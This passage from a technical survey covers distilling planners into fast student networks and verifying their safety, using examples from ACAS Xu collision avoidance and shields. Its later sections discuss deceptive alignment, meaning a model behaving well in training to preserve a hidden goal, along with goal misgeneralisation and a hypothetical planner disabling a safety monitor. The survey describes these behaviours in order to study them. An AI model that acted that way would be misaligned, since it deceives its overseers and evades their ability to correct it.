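4. It saves the rest of that plan, with one action from the terminal set's simple controller added at the end, as the next backup.

If the chosen plan is safe now, the saved plan will be safe at the next step, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. This proof requires a safe plan at the start and a model that predicts the system exactly, but unlike the proofs for robust planners, it does not require the student to be accurate.

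In simulation, a quadcopter flown by the student alone stayed within its limits in 84.8% of runs. With the check, it stayed within them in every run. The system used the backup on about 8% of steps and took 0.2 milliseconds per decision, roughly 10,000 times faster than the planner. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues classify approximations of planners by whether they preserve guarantees strictly, probabilistically or not at all. The student combined with the check and backup preserves the limits strictly, but the student alone does not.

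Other agents may not have a safe action to fall back on. A chatbot can usually refuse a request, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable. Its fallback has to include a way to finish or undo the move.

Distilling the checker as well as the planner reduces the computation needed for the check. In *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), models trained only to judge the safety of their own answers also gave safer answers to unfamiliar attacks. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that models trained to follow safety guidelines kept much of the benefit without the guidelines in the prompt, though they refused more harmless requests. But a distilled checker can make errors of its own. Hose and colleagues point out that replacing a safety filter with a network again requires an error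 bound that holds everywhere. If one network both proposes and checks, the same error can also cause a hazard and keep the check from detecting it.

Alternatively, designers can distil only the proposals and keep the original search or checker. When AlphaZero plays, for example, its network proposes moves and its search tests them. This approach keeps the most safety functions but saves the least time. KataGo's losses suggest that the checker should judge outcomes without relying on the network that proposes the actions.

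### How a student comes to depend on its shield

A shield that runs during training can change what the student learns. Suppose the student learns by reinforcement, and the shield replaces each hazardous action the student proposes with a safe one before execution. If the reward depends only on the executed action, the student receives no penalty for the hazardous proposal. It may even receive more reward than it would have for proposing its own second choice, because the shield's replacement can be better. The student also never visits the states that follow a hazardous action, so it does not learn how to recover from one.

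In the earlier example, 2% of proposals were hazardous and the checker missed 1% of those. If training with the shield in place lets hazardous proposals rise to 20%, the hazard rate rises from 2 to 20 in 10,000. If the shield then fails or someone removes it, the hazard rate is 20%.

Training can also raise the shield's miss rate, because it makes hazardous actions more likely if they get past the shield and earn a high reward. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that a system is at high risk of exploiting another system that supplies its training signal, and that the risk is lower when it only imitates demonstrations. Hose and colleagues' student is the lower-risk case, because it learned from the planner's own plans and the check was applied only after training.

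Designers who need a shield during training can reduce the student's dependence on it by recording the action the student proposed as well as the one the system took. They can then train the student on the teacher's action for that state, or subtract a penalty from the student's reward for every veto. The penalty does not cover hazards that the shield misses, so designers also need to test the student in a simulator with the shield off.

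## Proving agreement with the teacher: networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Some student networks are small enough for engineers to prove their properties directly instead of relying on run-time checks. The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its teacher is a finite table, so every state in the table has a definite right answer.

### A table too large for the aircraft

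ACAS Xu describes an encounter with seven numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities and penalties. They then used dynamic programming to score every advisory in every state on a grid, and the system picks the advisory with the best score.

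Even the thinned-out table used by Julian and colleagues had 120 million states and took up over 2 GB. Modern computers can hold that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they wanted something under 120 MB that would run on existing hardware. Decision trees of up to 100 MB chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states. A single 2.4 MB network reduced the disagreement to 2% but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Splitting the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, removed the delay.

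In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks were as safe on average as the teacher table. The probability of a near-collision was 1.45 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table.

Agreement in individual states may be much worse. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table at every grid point. The networks agreed with the table in 92–99% of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it gives a turn. Part of this gap may arise because they used a different table, with about 450 million states, far more than the one Julian and colleagues compressed.

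### Checking every input in a region

Formal verification proves a property for every input in a region, whereas a test checks one input at a time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. Showing that no counterexample exists proves the property.

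The ACAS Xu networks consist of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. A unit is off when z is negative and on otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and its worst input is easy to find. But each network has 300 units, so it can have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact solver that avoids trying most of these patterns. The solver treats the network as a system of linear equations and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. Its developers used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including that the network orders a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Its running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

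Relaxation is faster but less precise. It replaces each unit with simple upper and lower limits. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

The output is never above 0.5, which it reaches at x = 0.5. We want to prove that it is never above 0.6.

- **Ranges only.** h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0, so the output is at most 1. This is too loose, because h₁ and h₂ take those values at different inputs.
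- **Straight lines.** h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is at least 0 and at least 2x − 1. These limits depend on x, so they can be combined, and they show that the output is at most 0.75.
- **One split.** If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and the output is at most 0. If x is positive, h₁ is exactly x and the output is at most 0.5. Both cases satisfy the property, so it is proved.

This combination of limits and splitting is called branch and bound. It is the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They warn that verifiers often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a violation very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network.

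Proving a property of the student also doesn't show that the student agrees with its teacher. When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables themselves, four failed on at least one of the five tables (one for each previous advisory). These failures need not contradict the earlier proofs, which covered only some of the networks. But a student that satisfied all ten properties everywhere would have to disagree with its teacher.

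### Bounding the difference between two networks

Equivalence verification compares two networks. The usual property, ε-equivalence, requires their outputs to differ by at most ε for every input in a region. For a system like ACAS Xu, top-1 equivalence matters more, because it requires both networks to give the highest score to the same advisory. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that verifying top-1 equivalence is as hard in the worst case as verifying a single network.

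One approach joins the two networks into a larger one that outputs their difference. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, did this for ACAS Xu networks and compressed versions of them. But if a verifier bounds the two halves separately, the bound on the difference can be very loose. With the ranges above, the two-unit network's output lies between −1 and 1, so the difference between two identical copies appears to lie between −2 and 2.

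Differential verification instead tracks the difference from layer to layer. If the two networks have weights W and W′ in some layer and receive inputs v and v′, the difference in their weighted sums is

W(v − v′) + (W − W′)v′,

plus any difference in their constant terms. For identical copies, both parts are zero at every layer, so the bound is exactly zero. If the weights differ slightly, as they do after rounding or light pruning, the bound can stay small.

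This is of limited use for distillation, because a student trained from scratch has no reason to have weights similar to its teacher's, and the ACAS Xu teacher isn't a network. Teuber and colleagues also found that tracking differences doesn't help with top-1 equivalence, because a tiny difference can change which advisory is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. They therefore proposed requiring agreement only where the first network is confident, and their tool certified over four times as many such cases as α,β-CROWN.

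Published tests still use small networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that bounds the difference between two runs of the same network on similar inputs. The 817 test problems came from ACAS Xu and standard image-classification datasets. The method can fail to prove a true property.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement so that the two networks need to agree within ε on only a stated share of the region. The method also handles pruned networks, which have fewer units than the original. But a certificate for 99.9% of inputs still has the problem from the earlier road example, because the other 0.1% may contain all the hazards.

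### From single advisories to whole encounters

All the properties so far concern one output at a time. A network could order a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and still cause a collision by alternating between left and right, so that the aircraft flies almost straight. Ruling this out requires closed-loop verification, which follows the aircraft and the network together through a whole encounter.

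In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer proved that two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, avoid collisions, although both aircraft flew at fixed speeds in HorizontalCAS. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof covering every starting position for the 45-network controller.

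Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply one by working backwards from collisions:

1. List every state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation. Divide these states into small cells. The first attempt used about 1.27 million.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
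3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the network on them. Keep only the states in which it would have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, which means the cell is safe, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin. In the second case, the rounded system has a path to a collision.
5. Replay that path without rounding. If the collision disappears, use a finer grid and search again.

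The assumptions favoured the networks. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately. The search still usually found a collision in under a minute, and the collisions also occurred without rounding.

In one case, the network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path when the network turned the aircraft back. In a third, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's direction passed from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction, but the change is a large jump in the network's input.

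Random testing rarely found such cases. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When their relative altitude was changing, about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision. In every collision found in 150 million simulations of level flight, the aircraft using the networks was flying at 452 feet per second or slower, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

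Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft the networks guide flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes, covers only the system with rounded inputs, and checks for collisions once a second. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

These results do not show that compression caused the collisions, because Bak and Tran never ran the table in the same encounters. In the first case, the turn came as early as the system's range allowed, so the table might have failed too. Turning back towards the intruder looks more like a wrong decision, but the table could contain the same error. Julian and colleagues recorded near-collisions with the table, but their simulations included sensor noise and more varied flight paths, so they don't show whether the table would have failed in Bak and Tran's encounters.

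Outsiders could not easily make the comparison. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports that the networks' developers could not share the training data for regulatory reasons. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) describes earlier safety proofs for ACAS X, but those cover mathematical models of vertical advisories, with assumptions about factors such as pilot reaction time, and don't cover the horizontal ACAS Xu table. The evidence therefore shows that the networks are unsafe in these encounters, but it doesn't show that distillation lost safety properties the teacher had.

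### Storing every mistake

If the system rounds its inputs to the table's grid before running the network, the network can receive only a finite number of inputs, and engineers can check them all. Jia and Rinard checked all 860,672 states for one network in 0.4 seconds. Checking a larger network took 0.9 seconds, while a conventional verifier needed 171 seconds to check a single property of it. Running the checks on the computer that will be used in flight also avoids the floating-point rounding problem that affects other verifiers.

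A safety net uses the same exhaustive check to correct the student. Engineers compare the network with the table in every state and list the correct advisory for each state where the network is wrong. In use, the system checks this list first and runs the network only if the state isn't there. Unlike the run-time filters described earlier, a safety net doesn't simulate the consequences of an action, because the table already gives the correct advisory.

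Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The networks alone matched their tables in 99.65% and 97.77% of states, respectively, and with the stored corrections both systems matched at every grid point. A less accurate network with stored corrections would match its table just as closely, but the list of corrections would be longer.

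The memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table would need, but the simplified tables are much smaller. Their networks output only the best advisory, without the other scores, so the fair comparison is with a table that stores one advisory per state. At one byte each, that table would be smaller than either safety net. They estimate that a more compact list would reduce the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB, smaller than the one-byte table. A full-scale system might save more, but they did not build one.

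### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues represent the advisories exactly, using binary decision diagrams. They number the grid values of each input and write the numbers in binary, so that 30 bits identify a state. Looking up a state means checking one bit at a time until reaching an advisory. If two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation only once. This works well for ACAS Xu because large regions of neighbouring states have the same advisory.

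Asking the questions in a better order reduced the diagram for one table from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. Each finished diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for the original table, and gives the same advisory as the table in every state. On a desktop computer, the diagrams were also faster on average than the networks.

| System | Grid states | Plain table, one byte per state | Compressed version |
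| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HorizontalCAS | 2.2 million | 2 MB | Safety net, 5 MB |
| VerticalCAS | 36 million | 36 MB | Safety net, 234 MB |
| ACAS Xu, horizontal advisories | 449 million | 449 MB | Five decision diagrams, 12 MB |

Both methods discard the scores, which ACAS Xu uses for more than picking the best advisory. When sensors are noisy, it averages the scores over several states the aircraft might be in. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each one. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot handle several intruders directly, and storing the scores would make the diagrams much larger. Their exact agreement therefore applies to a single intruder in a known state.

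### Between the grid points

Real distances and angles rarely fall on the grid, so the guarantee's scope depends on how the teacher handles states between grid points. Julian and colleagues describe a table that uses the nearest grid point. A student that rounds the same way and is correct at every grid point then agrees with the teacher everywhere in the table's range. Christensen and colleagues say the original systems interpolate between scores instead. If so, rounding changes the advisory in some states. An earlier safety net, published by Mathieu Damour and colleagues in 2021, avoided this problem by verifying whole boxes of inputs and storing the table's entry for any box that failed. It covered only fixed speeds and aircraft with no vertical separation.

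Matching the table between grid points isn't always desirable. In one simulated encounter, the network's smoother response gave a warning seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near-collision.

These methods also depend on having few inputs. With 40 grid values for each of five inputs, there are about 100 million states, which Jia and Rinard's smaller network could process in under a minute. With ten inputs, the same check would take about 150 years.

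They also need a complete specification, meaning a teacher that has already given an answer for every state the student could face. Dynamic programming provides this for ACAS Xu. A human teacher could never label 100 million states. A planner could fill in a table that size, but at the reactor planner's speed of 0.71 seconds per decision, it would take more than two years on one computer.

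## Students that match the teacher's behaviour but pursue other goals

If engineers can check every answer a student will give, as they did for the collision-avoidance tables, it doesn't matter how the student computes those answers. Most students are too large to check this way, and what they do on unchecked inputs depends on what they learned. A student might, for example, learn to plan as its teacher does, but towards a different goal.

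Suppose the teacher is a planner that steers a robot carrying crates along a corridor to a loading dock. In every training run, the dock is at the east end. A student that plans to reach the dock and a student that plans to reach the east end both choose the teacher's action in every training state, so both have zero imitation loss. Later, builders move the dock to the west end, and the east door now opens onto a staircase. The teacher would turn west. The student with the wrong goal heads east, planning a route around any trolley that blocks the corridor, and falls down the stairs.

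A third student has memorised "go east" for every position. Its loss is also zero, but it has no goal and gets stuck at the trolley.

The general worry has five premises:

1. Many internal mechanisms fit the same training data.
2. Some of them search for ways to achieve a goal.
3. Training does not single out the teacher's goal.
4. On some new inputs, the student's goal and the teacher's goal call for different actions.
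5. A capable student can then do harm that the teacher would not do.

Most of the vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective is the inner objective (their term is "mesa-objective"). A proxy goal is an inner objective, such as reaching the east end, that differs from the intended one but leads to good results in training.

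### What imitation rules out

Imitation constrains a student's behaviour more than reward does. On a 3×3 grid, there are six shortest routes between opposite corners. If the reward depends only on arriving in four moves, a student can earn full reward with any of the six routes or any mixture of them. But if the teacher takes one route 70% of the time and each of the others 6% of the time, the forward KL is zero only for a student with the same probabilities.

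Training on reward also encourages strategies that nobody demonstrated. If a student finds that tampering with the reward sensor earns more reward than doing the task, training on reward reinforces the tampering. Imitation training penalises tampering, however much reward it earns, because the teacher doesn't do it. Only pure imitation has this advantage. Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent that maximises reward while staying close to a learned imitator can still behave very differently from the teacher.

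The imitation loss depends only on outputs. It does not constrain the student's behaviour in situations missing from the data, and constrains it very little in rare ones. A student can therefore match the teacher's distribution of actions almost perfectly and still behave differently when an unusual signal appears.

### Whether a planner's student learns to plan

David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that imitating a planning process is especially likely to produce a planner, because a competent imitator should recover roughly the process that generated the decisions, though probably with some errors. Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters. The errors may be harmless, designers may be able to restrict the student to mechanisms that don't plan, and a student that lacks the teacher's information may find a quite different solution.

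Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when learning to search is worthwhile. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each needing its own policy, and training can supply P units of "optimisation power". Building a search that contributes x units to every task costs f(x), and training spreads the remainder over all the tasks. Each task then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x.

If f(x) is 1,000x, search is worthwhile once there are more than 1,000 kinds of task. It would be worthwhile in chess, which has an enormous variety of positions, but not in a single corridor. Search can also describe good behaviour more briefly than a list of correct moves.

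Distillation can also discourage search, because designers usually want a fast student. Hubinger and colleagues expect penalties on running time to favour ready-made rules over search. If the student learns to search anyway, the same penalties favour a proxy goal that is quick to evaluate. A fast student may therefore be less likely to search, but more likely to pursue the wrong goal if it does.

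Theory shows that a model can learn to search by imitation. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training on suitably chosen search traces can produce a k-layer transformer that looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. It also cites Searchformer, a model that Lehnert and co-workers trained to imitate the search algorithm A* and then improved beyond it. In both cases the student was trained on the steps of the search, whereas many distilled planners are trained only on the chosen action.

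Leela Chess Zero is a better test of that case, because its move-suggesting network learns only from how often the tree search visited each move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. They found three signs that it uses future moves to choose the present one:

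- They replaced the network's internal values for one square with values from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the player's *next* move would land cut the odds of the correct present move as much as a fall from 50% to 13% would. Other squares, apart from those directly involved in the present move or the alteration, had much smaller effects.
- One attention head passes information from that future square back to the present move. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
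- A simple classifier could read the player's next move from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though its look-ahead varies a lot with the position. A student trained to copy a planner's choices can therefore learn some look-ahead without being shown any. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. The experiments also didn't test for an explicit objective that scores the options, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for look-ahead but much less so for goals.

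### Behaving well in order to keep a goal

A student that plans might also have a reason to hide its goal. In deceptive alignment, the student behaves well during training because it expects this to protect a different inner objective from modification.

In Hubinger and colleagues' example, training rewards an agent for going to corner A, but its inner objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent after each of the first two but not later. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective, and it goes to A in the other four. If it goes to A in the first two, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the last three.

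To follow this strategy, a student must have a goal that extends beyond the next training update, know something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. Ordinary behaviour cloning gives the student little reason to acquire such a goal, because its outputs do not affect the recorded situations it is trained on. But a teacher that plans over long periods may teach its student to care about the long term too.

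### The argument that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute premise 5 for students trained to imitate humans, at least where the harm is human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A student that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and training pushes the student to imitate well.

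The argument leaves room for smaller harms. It also relies on the student imitating well in new situations, but the records contain no examples of what a person would do with that much power. Cohen and Hutter support the argument by answering six arguments for the opposite view.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction can require choosing what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices, the "attention director", has accurate prediction as its goal and might try to seize outside resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the attention director has only seen its choices affect things inside the computation. A model in which those choices have no outside effects is simpler and fits that experience just as well, so the attention director would have no reason to think it could seize anything. This reply is weaker for on-policy training, where the student's outputs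 change its later inputs and learning about those effects can improve its predictions.

**The Cartesian demon.** Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that one source of malign hypotheses could be simulated beings, who might broadcast data that matches the predictor's observations in order to insert harmful errors later. He considers this possible rather than likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from a range of worlds worth influencing, and that a hypothesis that picks from the same range without any beings is simpler. In the debate under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano answered that the beings could replace the predictor's poor prior with a better one and find the truth faster. Deferral under disagreement is meant to limit the harm if Christiano is right.

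Krueger worries that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler explanation of human actions than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that a student has to fit the whole dataset, and no human has ever behaved like an agent that takes over the world to make sure it reaches a goal.

Krueger suggests that a student might copy a person's planning but not the limit on how far ahead the person looks. Suppose a teacher plans 10 steps ahead, and in every recorded situation a 1,000-step planner would have taken the same actions. Then the data contain no evidence of the limit. But if disabling a safety monitor would be useful only after 200 steps, the 1,000-step planner would have a reason to disable it and the 10-step planner would not. People's planning limits probably show in much of what they do, but a machine planner's limits may not show on a narrow set of tasks.

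**Character destiny.** In a 2022 story, Gwern Branwen imagined an AI that comes to see its own recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues that story. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that "humans wrote this" explains the training data better. Even if someone deliberately starts such a story, the student would continue it as a human author would, and no human author knows a plan that would really work. But a student with access to email and bank accounts could do serious damage by imitating a fictional villain of ordinary human ability.

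**The rational subroutine.** Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person's planning contains the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and that something must then carry out its plan. A simulation of a person gives the routine that person's goals, and nothing has to carry out the resulting plan. This argument is weaker for a student trained to imitate a planner, because training connects any planning it learns directly to its own actions, so its safety depends on which goal it learned.

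Cohen and Hutter object that Hubinger and colleagues' examples of deceptive alignment concern reinforcement learning, and that a student need not believe that the world lasts beyond the next update. They also argue that training would gradually remove deception. A deceptive student needs one part that works out what the teacher would do and another that decides whether to do it. During training the second part always decides to do it, so a constant could replace that part, and its parameters would be more useful for something else. Cohen and Hutter hedge this argument because the two parts may overlap in networks that reuse their weights.

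The strongest answer is that the parts need not be separate. In the forum debate, Evan Hubinger said that a general planner could work out afresh each time that good behaviour serves its goal. He compared two planners that differ only in their goals:

length of aligned planner − length of deceptive planner ≈ length of aligned goal − length of deceptive goal.

Almost any simple long-term goal would make a deceptive planner behave well in training, but an aligned planner has to encode the full intended goal. If training tends to produce short programs, it may therefore be more likely to produce a deceptive planner than an aligned one.

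This comparison applies less well to imitation than to reward, because a deceptive student still has to reproduce the teacher's action probabilities. If it can't work out those probabilities from its input, it has to store much the same information about the teacher as an honest student does, plus its different goal. Vanessa Kosoy also objected in the debate that a student can't wait until deployment to pursue that goal if deployment looks exactly like training. Hubinger doubted that designers could make the two look identical for a competitive system.

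Cohen and Hutter make a good case that a pure imitator of humans is unlikely to take over the world, but their case is weaker for a student whose teacher plans over long periods.

### Goals that fail to carry over

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The standard experiments use reinforcement learning. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies goal generalisation on a larger scale, with agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

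*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training which approximately maximises average reward can leave a proxy goal in place, but training which approximately minimises the worst expected regret cannot. For example, if the proxy goal and the intended goal differ in one training level out of 10,000, and following the proxy loses the full reward of 1 there, the average reward falls by only 0.0001 while the worst-case regret is 1. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always find the policy the theory requires.

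An imitation loss is also an average, so premises 3 and 4 plausibly apply to distilled students. There is less direct evidence from imitation, and most of it looks like ordinary shortcut learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples. Models trained with fixed instructions learned a shortcut and failed when the instructions changed. Varying the instructions during training stopped models from relying on the shortcut, and adding worked reasoning helped them with harder problems, such as larger grids in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These results can be explained without assuming that the models had hidden goals.

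*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's capabilities intact. This matters for premise 5 because a student could lose its teacher's caution but keep its skill. The paper also finds that training on the reason for a behaviour helps it generalise, which might help a robot learn that it goes east because the dock is there.

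None of these imitation experiments shows a student that developed a goal of its own and pursued it competently against its teacher's.

### Telling a wrong goal from an ordinary error

If we choose a goal after seeing the behaviour, we can always find one that fits. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly "optimises" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A claim about a student's inner objective therefore has to predict behaviour we haven't already observed.

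For the robot, testers could write down the suspected goal, "reach the east end", and block the corridor in ways that never occurred in training. A student with that goal should find new routes to the same wrong place, but one that only memorised "go east" should not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes this criterion in its formal definition, which requires the agent to be robustly capable of pursuing the wrong goal.

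Testers also need to rule out more ordinary explanations than a wrong goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends diagnosing imitation failures by checking data coverage, the length of history or action chunks, training choices and changes between training and deployment. Fixing the failure with more varied data wouldn't show which explanation was right, because training with the dock in other places would correct a wrong goal as well as a memorised habit.

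A network's error can easily look like a goal. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice of the chess network Leela at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. The correct move was usually forceful and often involved a sacrifice. In 68% of these cases Leela chose a quiet move instead, so it could appear to prefer safety on the board to winning.

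Several checks suggest instead that the network's mistakes came from habit. Look-ahead still worked in these positions. The search that acts as the network's teacher would have given the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the training target was not the cause. In 97% of cases, the network's separate estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the puzzles. They conclude that caution learned from ordinary games overrode the right answer in positions that had probably never occurred in training.

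The adjustment shows that a preference for safe play affected the output, but not that the network planned towards safety. The evidence for an inner objective would be stronger if testers found the part of a student that scores outcomes, changed which outcomes it scores highly, and saw the student plan competently for the new target. To look for deceptive alignment, testers would check whether the student's behaviour changes with cues about training or monitoring while the task stays the same.

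Another option is to ask the student about its goals. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that training language models to admit their own false answers also made them more likely to reveal hidden objectives. The effect largely disappeared when the models were trained to admit mistakes they would not have made themselves. The researchers already knew the hidden objectives, so they could check the models' answers. If a student's objective arose by accident, nobody would know the correct answer, and a deceptively aligned student would have a reason to lie.

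## Searching for the inputs where the student fails

If testers can't trust what a student reports about its goals, they have to search for the inputs where it fails. The search can also improve the student, because each failure can become training data.

Ordinary distillation minimises an average over inputs. The worst-case version of the problem is

min over students of [ max over x in X of d(student(x), teacher(x)) ],

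where X is the set of allowed inputs and d measures how much two outputs differ. The inner maximum is the student's largest disagreement with the teacher on any allowed input. If X includes every state the student can reach, and this maximum is below the error that a robust planner tolerates, the planner's guarantee carries over in full.

In the earlier road example, random testing often misses the student that always goes, but a tester who can choose the input can expose it immediately by blocking the road.

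A search still gives only a lower limit on the maximum, because testers may not have found the largest disagreement.

### Adversarial training with a teacher

Adversarial training turns the search into a loop:

1. An adversary, which may be a person or a program, looks for allowed inputs on which the student does badly.
2. The teacher gives its own output for those inputs.
3. The student trains on them, along with ordinary data.
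4. The adversary searches again, this time against the improved student.

*Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (2019) automates the search with a generator, a network that learns to produce inputs on which the student and teacher differ. As the student learns to match the teacher on these inputs, the generator has to produce new ones. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also lets the designer choose which class of image the generator produces. Both methods maximise the average disagreement over the generator's output, so a dangerous input that the generator rarely produces has little effect on training.

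Adversarial training needs a correct output for each input the adversary invents, which usually limits the inputs it can use. Image researchers often handle this by allowing only changes too small to alter the right answer. In distillation, the teacher can supply the correct output for any input its safety argument covers, so the adversary can search that whole range.

The disadvantage is that a search may have to query the teacher many times for each failure it finds. Designers could guide the search with an approximation of the teacher that takes less compute and send only the most suspicious inputs to the teacher itself, but they would then miss inputs on which the approximation and the student make the same mistake.

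*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) applied the loop to image classifiers. For each training image, the method searches for the small change that most increases the student's error, then trains the student's output on the changed image to match the teacher's output on the original.

They compared this with plain distillation, in which the student sees only unchanged images. The table shows the results of plain distillation for a small student, MobileNetV2, when the teachers' training had included attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

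| Teacher and dataset | Teacher, ordinary images | Student, ordinary images | Teacher, under attack | Student, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | 76.9 | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 92.5 | 45.8 | 5.5 |
| WideResNet with TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 56.6 | 21.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 59.9 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 1.3 |

The retention assumption clearly fails in the WideResNet result on CIFAR-10. The student was more accurate than its teacher on ordinary images but kept only about an eighth of the teacher's accuracy under attack. Robust distillation from the ResNet18 teacher did much better. That student was more accurate than its teacher under attack, though it still classified only 50.2% of attacked images correctly.

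Goldblum and colleagues' method assumes that changing the image should not change the answer. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) instead runs the teacher on the changed image and mixes its output with the true label. For a planner, running the teacher on the changed input makes more sense, because the change may alter which action is right.

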